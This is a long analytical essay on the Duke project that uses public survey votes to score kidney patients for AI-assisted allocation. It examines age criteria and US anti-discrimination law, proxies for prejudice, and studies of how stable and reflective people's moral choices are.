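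An age rule can insult older people even when there is a good reason for it. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, argues that people who object to age criteria often accept that the old are nearer to death but are offended by the suggestion that old people are worth less. In two analyses in 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued saving people over 70 at about two-fifths less than saving others. Protesters responded by coming to one of its meetings wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off".

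Eidelson was writing about the waiting list, but this objection applies at least as strongly to the Duke scores. A published table that gives a healthy 30-year-old 1.000 and an otherwise identical 70-year-old 0.070 looks very much like a list of what each patient's life is worth. The researchers deny that a score four times as high makes a patient four times as important to save, but that might not reassure a 70-year-old who lost a tie because of the scores.

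### How American kidney allocation already uses age

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) faced a version of this dispute when it redesigned the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors, in a review that began in 2003. Under the old rules, some older patients received kidneys that could have far outlasted them, while some younger patients outlived theirs and went back on the list for another. The new rules, which took effect in 2014, sent the longest-lasting kidneys to the patients likely to live longest.

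Each adult on the list gets an estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS) score based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes status and whether the patient has had an organ transplant before. A separate index ranks the kidneys by how long they should last. The 20% of adults with the best survival scores get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. Eidelson reports the OPTN committee's estimate that this would add 8,380 years of life annually.

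The score does not affect who gets the other kidneys, which accounted for about 84% of transplants from 2019 to 2021. It is also fairly rough, with a c-statistic of about 0.69. This means that, given two recipients who live for different lengths of time, it puts them in the right order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A separate rule gives patients under 18 priority for the 35% of kidneys likely to last longest, because a long wait can harm their growth and development, according to a patient brochure from the American hospital system Erlanger (2019). Children also get extra points in the national exchange. The harm from waiting is a medical reason specific to childhood, and someone could accept it while rejecting both the life-years and the fair-innings arguments. The rule also ranks patients differently from the complete lives system, which would put a 25-year-old ahead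 of a three-year-old.

*Policies*, a log kept by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, lists no revision of the survival score or of children's priority between March 2021 and its latest entry, on November 13, 2025. The OPTN did remove the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index for kidneys in October 2024.

Supporters of the Duke approach could reasonably argue that the waiting list already disfavours older adults. But the OPTN uses the survival score mostly to decide which kidney a patient gets, and a 70-year-old who misses out on the most durable ones can still be offered another. In a kidney exchange, the Duke scores would decide whether that patient got a match at all. Ross and Thistlethwaite (2012), in *Age Should Not Be Considered in the Allocation of Deceased Donor Kidneys*, would keep age out of allocation among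 adults. As Eidelson summarises their view, patients are entitled to an equal chance of a kidney, but not to a kidney that will last equally long. An age-based tie-breaker would deny older patients that equal chance.

The OPTN's purpose doesn't fit the Duke program well either. The OPTN matches long-lasting kidneys with patients likely to live long, which prevents waste and spares some people a second transplant. The Duke program never compares the likely life of a kidney with that of its recipient, so it would give priority to a 30-year-old even for a kidney unlikely to last him ten years.

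### What does the law allow?

The main American law is the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which bars programmes that receive federal money from excluding people, denying them benefits or otherwise discriminating against them because of their age. Eidelson sees little doubt that it covers the transplant hospitals in the OPTN, but courts have hardly interpreted it. He found a catalogue that lists only 18 reported cases, most of which judges dismissed on preliminary grounds. The Constitution adds little protection, because the Supreme Court doesn't scrutinise age classifications as closely as racial ones.

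The Act has three broad exceptions:

- A programme may use reasonable factors other than age, even if they affect older people more.
- It may draw age distinctions that a law authorises. Federal regulations read "law" here to mean a statute.
- It may take age into account where this is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective stated in a statute.

The third exception matters most for kidneys. Under the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) test for this exception, a programme can use age as a proxy for another characteristic only if it needs to know that characteristic to operate normally or to meet its statutory objective. Age must also be a reasonable measure of the characteristic, and measuring the characteristic directly for each person must be impractical.

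The test has already changed kidney policy. A 2011 draft would have given patients within 15 years of the donor's age preference for most kidneys. Federal officials objected that a patient 16 years from the donor's age is not very different medically from one 14 years away. They accepted the survival score because it used age as a proxy for conditions, such as heart disease, that the OPTN's records didn't cover.

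Eidelson finds this distinction hard to defend. The survival score also has a cut-off, and someone will miss it because of one birthday. Both plans use age to predict how long a patient will live, and calling it a medical variable doesn't change that. His most charitable explanation is that using age sends a less demeaning message when it is one part of a medical estimate than when it openly decides the matter. The idea of matching by age has survived, and Giorgakis (2025) argues for it again in *Fixing a Mismatch*.

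Even if age is a good predictor, that may not be enough to justify using it. HHS once considered a medical school that rejects applicants over 35 because younger graduates will practise for longer. It accepted that age might be a reasonable measure of how long graduates will practise, but said that the school's basic purpose was to train competent doctors and that broad appeals to efficiency couldn't justify the exclusion. Eidelson thinks the OPTN has a better case than the school, since federal rules require it to make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them, but he regards the question as open.

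A survey-based age weight would be much harder to justify. Its defenders would first have to say what other characteristic age is a proxy for. The votes don't show this, and a preference for youth in itself would fail at this step because age would not be a proxy for anything. If age is meant to be a proxy for expected survival, defenders would need outcome data to show that it predicts survival and that the size of the weight is reasonable. More than 90% of participants chose the younger of two otherwise identical patients, but this is not evidence for either claim.

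They would also have to show that the programme needs the weight. This looks very difficult for a tie-breaker in a kidney exchange, because the weight adds no transplants and exchanges already operate without ranking adults by age.

Fair innings fits the law even less well. Age is the number of years a patient has lived, not a proxy for it, so the test for proxies doesn't seem to cover it. A lawyer could argue that fair innings is part of distributing organs "equitably", as the National Organ Transplant Act requires, but the Act doesn't say so, and HHS counts only objectives that a statute expressly states. Persad (2019), in the *Boston College Law Review*, defends a "lifetime justice" approach to age criteria in health care, which would consider both the years a patient can gain and the years already lived. The safest way to use such a principle in an allocation program would be for Congress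 to put it in a statute.

These conclusions are inferences from how HHS and Eidelson treat the waiting list, since no court has ruled on anything like the Duke scores. The Act might not cover every private exchange, though it would probably cover a hospital that takes Medicare money.

### If age stands for life expectancy

The most promising legal and ethical defence is that participants treated age as a proxy for life expectancy. They had no other information about how long the patients would live, and a 30-year-old will usually outlive a 70-year-old. The first survey supports this only weakly, because 80 people proposed age and just eight proposed the category that included life expectancy and quality of life after the transplant. But some of the 80 may have thought that age already covered life expectancy.

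If participants did care about life expectancy, a program could use it directly, estimating survival from the four easily collected facts behind the survival score without asking anyone to vote on age. The results would sometimes differ from the Duke ranking. A 45-year-old with diabetes, many years of dialysis and a failed transplant might have worse prospects than a healthy 60-year-old, but an age weight would rank the 45-year-old first.

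This wouldn't remove age from the decision, because any good estimate of survival includes it, but its weight would come from outcome data. Adding the survey weight as well would count age twice. An exchange would also have to test the estimate on its own patients, who receive kidneys from living donors, and decide whether a prediction that is right about 69% of the time is good enough to choose between them. It would still need a moral argument for preferring longer survival. The OPTN has accepted that preference for the best kidneys but not for the whole waiting list, and it abandoned an earlier plan to rank patients by the years of life they would gain.

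Researchers could test whether people prefer younger patients for reasons other than the years they would gain by telling participants that both patients would gain exactly ten years. If people then stopped caring about age, the survey weight would have no further use. If they still preferred the 30-year-old, they might be thinking of fair innings, which is a serious moral position. Its supporters would have to say how long an innings is, whether years of illness count towards it and what happens to people who have had theirs.

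A final pair of patients, aged 75 and 85, would help to isolate the bare preference for younger patients. Both would gain ten years and both are over 70, so neither the life-years argument nor a strict fair-innings rule gives a reason to choose between them. Some participants might say that the 85-year-old has still had more life, which extends the fair-innings idea beyond any normal span. Others might say only that they would rather save the younger one, without giving a reason. As Bunnik says of public opinion on organs generally, what people want doesn't establish what a policy ought to be, so if that preference is the only ground for choosing, the 85-year-old could fairly ask for a coin toss.

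## Can prejudice be filtered out of the public's answers?

When people prefer one patient to another without giving a reason, the preference may be harmless or prejudiced. The Duke method treats both alike because the Bradley-Terry model uses only people's choices, not their reasons. A vote against a heavy drinker lowers his score by the same amount whether it comes from contempt or from careful thought about responsibility. The matching program then applies that score to every patient with the same profile. A patient who loses a tie learns only that a computer selected someone else.

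The prejudice objection is that this process turns people's attitudes, whatever their origin, into a uniform rule that looks neutral. Freedman and colleagues raise part of this objection themselves, writing that people often show racial and gender biases they would reject on reflection, and that the method in their paper reduces this problem without fully solving it.

Some evidence suggests that people would see such a program as neutral. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and whether AI should help decide. Several expected a computer to be objective or free of human bias. Some worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that AI would be more detached. A program trained on their answers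 would reproduce those biases. But others worried that AI might be biased against marginalised groups, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may discount moral decisions they believe came from AI.

The Duke team replies that the alternative, a hospital ethics committee, is also biased. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* is a transcript of interviews with three of the researchers, whose work the foundation helped to fund. In it, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that committee members can have biases that they are unaware of and that nobody can easily check, whereas researchers can test a program and fix it. The comparison is fair, but testing finds only the problems that researchers look for. The team describes four safeguards against prejudice across several papers, but only two shaped the published scores: a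 rule for choosing attributes, and leaving race and similar facts out of the profiles.

### Counting only what more people accept than reject

The researchers considered an attribute only if more people in the first survey thought it should count than thought it should not, which excluded race. In the later interviews by Keswani and colleagues, almost all participants said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should be irrelevant.

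The rule excluded race because the participants rejected it, and would have included race if most of them had wanted it to count. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts in the interviews that a machine given the moral beliefs of a century ago could have been quite different from one built today, and he suspects that today's beliefs still contain mistakes.

Criminal record and contribution to society both passed the test, by nine mentions to four and by seven to three. The researchers left them out of the second survey only because too few people had mentioned them. The margins are also small. If people were evenly divided, chance alone would produce a margin at least this large in favour about 13% of the time for criminal record and about 17% of the time for contribution to society. A bigger study with room for more attributes could have given both of them a weight. Keswani and colleagues did include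 past serious crimes and the hours a patient would work after the transplant in the comparisons they showed interviewees, though they aimed to study people's reasoning and not to produce scores.

Three of those interviewees opposed using criminal records because of existing systemic biases, which unequal treatment in kidney allocation could worsen. Sinnott-Armstrong sees the same danger. He imagines North Carolina counting criminal records and California ignoring them. After some years, people in North Carolina might notice that most of the murderers in prison were African American and that their rule was introducing racial bias. He would let each state try its own policy and learn from the other. But patients would be passed over for kidneys while the state learned, and nobody would notice the pattern unless someone had recorded those patients' race.

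A majority rule also ignores the quality of people's reasons. Four participants who have never thought about how policing affects criminal records would outvote three who understand it.

The team later asked people directly about a list of attributes. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports that the vast majority would exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Participants disagreed about mental health, dependents and criminal records. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore sort attributes into three lists: relevant, irrelevant and controversial. This is better than including every attribute that wins a majority by one vote, because an exchange could leave out everything on the controversial list. They concede that researchers can introduce their own biases when editing participants'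 wording and filling gaps, so they would check the edited list with new participants.

### Hiding race and other forbidden attributes

The Duke profiles listed a patient's initials, age, drinking and other illnesses, but not race, sex or religion. A participant who wanted to favour white patients could not do so directly. This is an advantage over a committee that meets patients or reads their files. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare leaving out these details to Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society.

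In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong says that computers can't be biased about a patient's race if nobody enters it. This is too strong, as his own example of criminal records shows. The 2021 paper is more careful and warns that postcodes carry information about race and wealth. A permitted attribute that carries information about a forbidden one is called a proxy.

Drinking could be a proxy too. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 patients. Medical records list 30% of group A and 15% of group B as heavy drinkers. The program matches 50% of heavy drinkers and 70% of everyone else, and has no information about group membership.

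| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinkers on record | 300 | 150 |
| Heavy drinkers who get a match (50%) | 150 | 75 |
| Other patients | 700 | 850 |
| Other patients who get a match (70%) | 490 | 595 |
| All patients who get a match | 640 (64%) | 670 (67%) |

The gap between the groups is the difference in recorded drinking multiplied by the difference in match rates:

(0.30 − 0.15) × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.03

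Group A therefore gets 30 fewer transplants than group B, even if nobody who answered the survey was prejudiced against it. The figures depend on what doctors write down as well as what patients drink. Suppose that 30% of each group drinks heavily, but doctors record all the heavy drinkers in group A and only half of those in group B. The table would look the same, and the whole gap would come from the doctors' record-keeping.

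A gap between groups isn't always unfair. Giving children priority helps whichever racial group has more children, but few people would call that racial bias, because there is a good reason to help children. Counting past drinking against patients is harder to defend without evidence that it predicts how a kidney transplant will go.

Participants may also infer details that researchers leave out. Eight of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Someone who reads "5 alcoholic drinks per day" might likewise picture a poor man, or a member of a particular ethnic group, and judge the patient accordingly. If many participants did this, the weight given to drinking would partly reflect their attitudes to the people they pictured. Researchers could check for this by asking participants afterwards to describe the patients they imagined.

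### Comparing what people say with what they choose

In *AI Methods in Bioethics*, Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) propose a safeguard against biases that people have but don't approve of. Researchers would ask people which attributes ought to count, then use their choices to estimate which ones do. If participants say that religion is irrelevant but keep choosing patients of one religion over similar patients of another, the researchers would change the model to ignore religion.

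Comparing people's stated views with their behaviour could reveal the kind of bias that Sinnott-Armstrong describes in the interviews. He imagines sitting five feet from an African American stranger when he would have sat one foot from a white one. He wouldn't want to behave like that, but he might not notice that he had.

The comparison requires participants to see the forbidden attribute, such as religion, so researchers can't also hide it from all of them. Researchers could instead show it to half of the participants and hide it from the rest.

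Researchers also have to remove the bias in the right way, especially if they are learning from a committee's past decisions, where drinking and group membership may be linked. Suppose a committee judging the two groups in the table deducts two points for heavy drinking and, without admitting it, one point for belonging to group A. Two-thirds of the heavy drinkers belong to group A, but only 45% of the other patients do. If the researchers delete the information about groups and then estimate the penalty for drinking, they will get about 2.2 points, because the estimate will include part of the penalty for belonging to group A. They should estimate both penalties together and then set the one for group A to zero, which leaves the penalty for drinking at two. The problem doesn't arise in a survey like Duke's, where every combination of attributes appears equally often.

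More basically, this safeguard catches only attributes that people say should not count at all. Suppose participants think drinking should matter slightly, but stigma leads them to give it enormous weight. The researchers would find that drinking counts in both the participants' statements and their choices, and would correct nothing. Asking people how much it should count might not help, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find people worse at reporting weights than at naming relevant attributes. Similarly, most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of weighting attributes but could describe only their relative importance, not precise amounts.

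When people's statements and choices differ, it also isn't obvious which is mistaken. One interviewee had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to think that the ability to work might indicate quality of life. The safeguard would treat the influence of working hours as a bias and remove it, although the interviewee had found a new reason to consider them.

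### Correcting the results by group

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would check the results for any bias that still gets through. They would compare a Black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal", and adjust the program if the chances differed. They acknowledge in a footnote that this check requires a record of patients' race, which the program isn't supposed to use when it ranks them.

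Taken literally, their comparison would miss the bias in the invented example. Heavy drinkers have a 50% chance of a match in both groups, and everyone else has a 70% chance in both, so the groups do equally well when the researchers compare patients with the same drinking habits. The gap appears only when they compare whole groups without adjusting for drinking. They therefore have to decide in advance the disputed question of whether drinking is a fair reason for patients to have different chances.

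Closing the gap involves a further moral choice. Equal rates would give each group 655 of the example's 1,310 transplants, so 15 would have to move from B to A. If the change affected only heavy drinkers, they would have a 55% chance of a transplant in group A and a 40% chance in group B. Two patients with the same drinking history would then have different prospects because of their group, which is what hiding the attribute was meant to prevent. If the attribute were race, the policy could also face close scrutiny in American courts. The exchange could instead stop counting drinking, which would give everyone about a 65.5% chance but discard the preference that the survey was designed to include. Or it could reduce the penalty for drinking and accept a smaller gap.

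A small exchange might have trouble even detecting the problem. With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap of three percentage points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Each group would need about 2,000 patients for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Simulations would help because researchers can run them as often as they like, but the simulations would need accurate data on how drinking records differ between groups.

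### What would an ideal observer choose?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg combine these corrections in a larger proposal, which they call Artificial Improved Democracy (AID). They would find out what people would judge if they avoided ignorance, confusion and bias, and build those judgments into a program.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the underlying theory from moral philosophy, citing a 1951 paper by Roderick Firth. Their ideal observer is informed, rational and impartial. Roughly, people are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only claim that this disapproval is evidence of wrongness, not that it makes an act wrong, as some philosophers think. They can therefore accept that even an ideal observer might be mistaken.

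AID begins with surveys like Duke's, but a computer then learns a separate model of each person's choices and tests it on new cases. The main addition is an attempt to predict how those choices would change under better conditions.

The model for correcting ignorance comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that later research confirmed this. For kidney allocation, they would similarly give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices changed. To detect confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine attributes. Complexity might have confused a participant who gave an attribute great weight only when there were nine, though the attribute might also matter more in combination with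 the others.

One proposal is to use the program as a check on a surgeon's judgment, rather than let it decide alone. In the example given, a surgeon is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to choose who will get a kidney. A program trained on the surgeon's own earlier judgments could predict what the surgeon would say when rested and unbiased. If the prediction differed from the choice the surgeon was about to make, that would be a reason to reconsider.

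Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all of these methods. In the undated interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong says that an early demonstration predicted people's actual choices better than chance, but less well than the team had hoped. Predicting what people would choose if they were ideal is presumably harder, because there are no ideal choices to compare the predictions with.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

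AID has a clearer procedure for correcting ignorance than for correcting bias. Researchers can give people information and see how their answers change, but they can't make people impartial. They need a list of things that an impartial person would ignore, and any such list depends on a moral view. If the list includes race but not drinking, someone must have decided that choosing by race is biased and that choosing by drinking need not be. The survey measures what people think about that question, not whether they are right.

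Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that they apply only standards people already accept. Most people agree that prejudice shouldn't influence moral judgments, and they criticise others for it even when they overlook it in themselves. Correcting a prejudiced judgment is like correcting a slip of the tongue, since the speaker knows the grammar and would recognise the mistake. AID is therefore meant to help people "apply their own standards".

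Filtering out a bias is a good answer to the worry about prejudice when participants reject the bias. A participant who sincerely thinks religion is irrelevant has no reason to object if a model of her judgments leaves it out.

But the authors use two definitions of bias. In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong defines it as basing a decision on factors that you yourself think you shouldn't use. In the 2021 paper, a biased judgment is one that results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that "should not affect" it, whatever the person thinks. A committed racist who openly says race should count is unbiased by the first definition and biased by the second. The paper notes that most participants reject race, and adds in parentheses that researchers could also exclude it on other grounds. In a society of committed racists, researchers would have to rely entirely on those other grounds, which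 couldn't come from the survey.

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that North Carolina and California may have different policies on criminal records, but he says it would be "horrendous" for a state to refuse kidneys to African Americans. He is right, and he doesn't make this judgement depend on a vote. But it sets a limit on what the public may choose, and AID needs a defence of where that limit lies.

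### Prejudices that people endorse

Stigma against addiction is harder to filter out than racism, because many people think it reasonable to hold drinking or drug use against a patient. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that most participants in the team's later survey wanted smoking and drug and alcohol abuse to count, even when they happened before diagnosis. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees said that if patients had been warned, their past behaviour "should absolutely matter".

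Any stigma behind such views could pass all four safeguards. In Duke's first survey, far more people accepted behavioural health as a factor than rejected it. The second survey showed drinking openly in every profile. Participants' choices matched the stated view that drinking should count, so comparing the two would reveal nothing to correct. A check for differences between racial groups wouldn't show whether heavy drinkers had been treated unfairly.

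Some people who penalise drinkers hold a considered view about responsibility, so AID would have to separate their judgments from those based on stigma, using only standards that both groups accept.

Giving people more information might filter out some prejudice. Researchers could tell some participants that addiction is partly hereditary and that carefully selected patients with alcohol-related liver disease do well after transplants. If those participants then held drinking against patients much less, their original answers probably depended on ignorance. But someone could think that a drinker deserves to wait without having any facts wrong. If participants still penalized drinkers after learning these facts, the penalty would count as an improved judgment under AID, which would give it more authority than a raw survey answer.

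A better way to use people's own standards is to check whether they apply them consistently, as in the comparison between a drinker and a reckless skier. This could expose some prejudices that people endorse, but it doesn't determine how they should correct them. A participant who penalised the drinker but excused the skier could become consistent by penalising the skier too.

The interviewer asked Jana Schaich Borg, the neuroscientist on the Duke team, what happens if a person's moral judgment is inherently biased. She answered that the program could also compare that person with a local group, a profession or the whole population. Someone whose judgments turned out to be unusual might then reconsider them. This could help an unusually prejudiced surgeon in a fair-minded hospital. But where nearly everyone shares the prejudice, the comparison would reassure the majority and cast doubt on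 the few people who don't share it.

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer returned to the subject in their book *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024). According to *AI Ethics*, a review from Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, they list several problems with training AI only on examples of human judgment, including that some people may find other people's moral views reprehensible. They propose combining these examples with principles, and use kidney allocation to show how. The chapter apparently ends with a version of AID, since the bookseller Librairie Coréenne lists its last section as "Artificially Enhanced Democracy".

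Combining principles with examples could deal with prejudices that the public endorses if some principles were fixed regardless of public opinion, such as a rule against using race and perhaps one against blaming patients for addiction. In the 2021 version, however, the principles were little more than a list of relevant attributes, drawn mainly from surveys. A prejudice the public endorsed could therefore enter through the list as well as through the choices.

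Schaich Borg's more recent plans still rely on the user's standards. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, a set of slides, she describes a "moral GPS" that people would train and correct when they were calm and had time to think. They could see how their model worked and might discover things about their own views. A surgeon who saw how heavily her model penalised drinkers might be shocked and reduce the penalty, but another surgeon might see the same penalty and approve.

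Researchers have also begun to use answers like these to judge other systems. *Who Gets the Kidney?* measures how closely each language model's choices match the overall pattern of human participants' choices, in cases that include age, past drinking and number of dependents. By that measure, a model that never held past drinking against a patient would count as poorly aligned, even though the American Medical Association's code says a patient's contribution to the illness shouldn't affect who gets treatment.

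## Do the surveys capture what people think on reflection?

Putting people's survey answers into a matching program, or judging a language model by how well it agrees with them, assumes that the answers show what those people think. The Duke survey asked about each pair of patients once, in a single sitting, and participants had to pick one of the two. Much of the evidence that this isn't enough to show what people think comes from the Duke group's own later work, which repeated the same choices on different days, let people toss a coin, and asked them to explain their reasons.

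### The same choice on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. After exclusions, the researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Patients in the second study differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

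Three of the six repeated pairs in the second study had an obvious answer, and participants gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. For the three hard pairs, the figure was 86% to 88%. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time when she answers the same question twice. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. The abstract gives a rate of changed answers of around 10–18% for hard cases, but the rate was 10% to 14% for the four pairs that clearly divided people (one in the first study and three in the second).

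Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the hard pairs, people took a median of eight seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and six over the others. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. The best explanation was that some decisions were close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then added up the weights for each patient. The closer the two totals were, the more often the person switched (a correlation of 0.43 for the hard pairs).

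Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average, while predictions from models of two different people matched on 73.4%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each model of a whole person used all of that person's sessions, while each session model had at most 60 answers to learn from. Even when the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, the session models' predictions matched only 88.6% of the time. People's true agreement with themselves is therefore probably well above 80%.

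Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey may be good enough where the answer is clear. But they conclude that policy on something as serious as kidney allocation shouldn't rest on studies that never check whether answers change over time. The 2020 Duke study, which shares three authors with theirs, didn't check this.

### Noise and disagreement

One reply is that a survey of hundreds of people averages out individual wavering. This is partly right. Suppose that a share π of people lean towards patient A, and that everyone gives her own usual answer a fraction *s* of the time. The share of votes for A will be about:

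π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*)

If 70% lean towards A and *s* is 0.86, A gets about 64% of the votes. The noise shrinks the majority but doesn't reverse it, so it changes the size of the Bradley-Terry scores more than their order. This limits the harm because the matches depend mostly on the order.

Averaging works less well if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55% lean towards A but choose it only 80% of the time, while the other 45% choose B 95% of the time. A then gets about 46% of the votes and loses. Averaging also leaves close votes uncertain. The vote was 138 to 151 in the Duke pair whose result the scores predict wrongly. If those 289 people wavered as much as Boerstler's participants did over hard pairs, each patient's total would typically change by seven or eight votes in a repeat of the survey. A shift of seven votes towards the losing patient would have reversed the result.

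Disagreement is a different problem, because asking more people doesn't remove it. Imagine 100 people choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker. In one version, 50 always choose the younger patient and 50 always choose the lighter drinker. In the other, all 100 find the choice impossible and answer at random. A single survey would show a roughly 50–50 split in both versions. But half the public would think the program's choice was wrong in the first version, while nobody would have much reason to object to either choice in the second.

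Asking people the same question repeatedly helps show whether a near-even split comes from guessing or from disagreement. In one of Boerstler's hard pairs, people chose between a patient who would gain ten years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, and an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The first patient got 52.9% of the votes. If everyone had been guessing, people would have given their more common answer only about 59% of the time over 20 repeats, but they gave it 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people who leaned fairly firmly in opposite directions, and few of them were as close to indifferent as their average vote.

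### Letting people toss a coin

The opposite can also happen, when a large majority includes people who would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to "flip a coin". In the table, the "preferred patient" is the patient in each pair who got more votes.

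| | Preferred patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could toss a coin (62 people) | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If people who wanted a coin toss would have picked at random when they had to choose, giving each patient half of the 275 coin votes should reproduce the first group's result. In that group, where people had to choose, the preferred patient got 83%. Splitting the coin votes gives 77%, and ignoring them gives 89%. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant, but the test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

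Offering a coin toss never changed which patient got more votes, but it showed that a large majority didn't always mean most people wanted to choose between the patients. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who were offered a coin toss chose it. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred a coin toss when it was available. The drinking levels in the Duke survey were much further apart, so fewer people might have wanted a coin toss there.

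In a second survey, 132 people judged 40 random pairs each with the coin available, and 26 of them never used it. For the other 106, the researchers tested five possible reasons for choosing it: the patients were too similar, they were too different, neither had a strong enough claim, both had strong claims, or neither was better on every attribute. Each reason became a formula that gives a score *S* to each of the three responses. The chance of a response *r* is then:

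P(*r*) = *e*^*S*ᵣ / (*e*^*S*₀ + *e*^*S*₁ + *e*^*S*₂)

Here 0 stands for the coin, and 1 and 2 stand for the patients. In the "too similar" version, a patient's score is that patient's value minus the other's, and the coin's score is fixed. If the first patient's value is higher by 1 and the coin's score is 0.5, the first patient has a 57% chance of being chosen, the second 8% and the coin 35%. If the patients' values are equal, the coin's chance rises to 45%.

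"Too similar" was the best fit for 29 people, "both have strong claims" for 22, "too different" for 11 and "neither is strong enough" for eight. The idea that neither patient was better on every attribute was not the best fit for anyone. A small neural network did best for 30 people, but it doesn't explain their choices. Two simpler models fitted the remaining six. Each person gave only 20 answers for fitting the models and 20 for testing them, so many of these labels could be wrong, but the overall variety is harder to dismiss.

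When people choose a coin flip to decide between two patients, their reason matters for a matching program. Someone who thinks the patients are nearly identical may not mind which one the program picks. Someone who thinks both have strong claims may want a lottery because it is fair. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that others want to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it. A survey that makes all of these people choose a patient records a preference that some of them don't have.

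### Telling people what they value

In a third line of work, researchers tried to change people's choices by telling them, falsely, what their own values were. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned participants to be told that an AI had found they cared about either patients' life expectancy or how many dependents patients had. Every choice was between a patient with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependents.

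In the first study, 91 participants made ten choices, received a verdict and then made the same ten choices again. The verdict had no detectable effect. In the second, 322 people answered some general questions, and those who received a verdict got it before making any choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56% of choices, compared with 45% for people given no verdict, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The verdict about dependents had no clear effect.

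In the third study, with 369 people, some of the verdicts came from "expert psychologists" instead of an AI. Without a verdict, people favoured life expectancy 40% of the time. This rose to 45% after the AI verdict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the same verdict from the psychologists it was 60%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Again, verdicts about dependents made no clear difference.

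Most of the verdicts had little effect, and people who had already made ten choices weren't swayed, perhaps because they had settled on a rule. But one false sentence attributed to experts shifted the balance between two serious moral considerations by 20 percentage points. Some of the people it swayed probably had no settled view beforehand. The result also matters for any program that shows users a model of their own moral judgments, since users might change their judgments to match a wrong model. The studies predate chatbots, so an "AI" verdict might have a different effect today.

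### What people said when asked to explain

Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews, held between January and July 2024, show more about how people reach these judgments. The interviewees imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which attributes should count, then explained whom they would choose in each of three pairs of patients. In the first pair, two attributes that the interviewee considered important favored different patients. The other two pairs came from Boerstler's study, where people had often changed their answers, so the interviews probably show more difficulty than ordinary cases would. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of the Boerstler pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

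Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise didn't treat an attribute as a simple scale. Some, having learned at the start that patients survive five to ten years on average on dialysis, counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. Others ignored small differences. One dismissed a two-year gap in waiting time because the patient who had waited less stood to gain five more years of life. Attributes also interacted. Two interviewees thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely.

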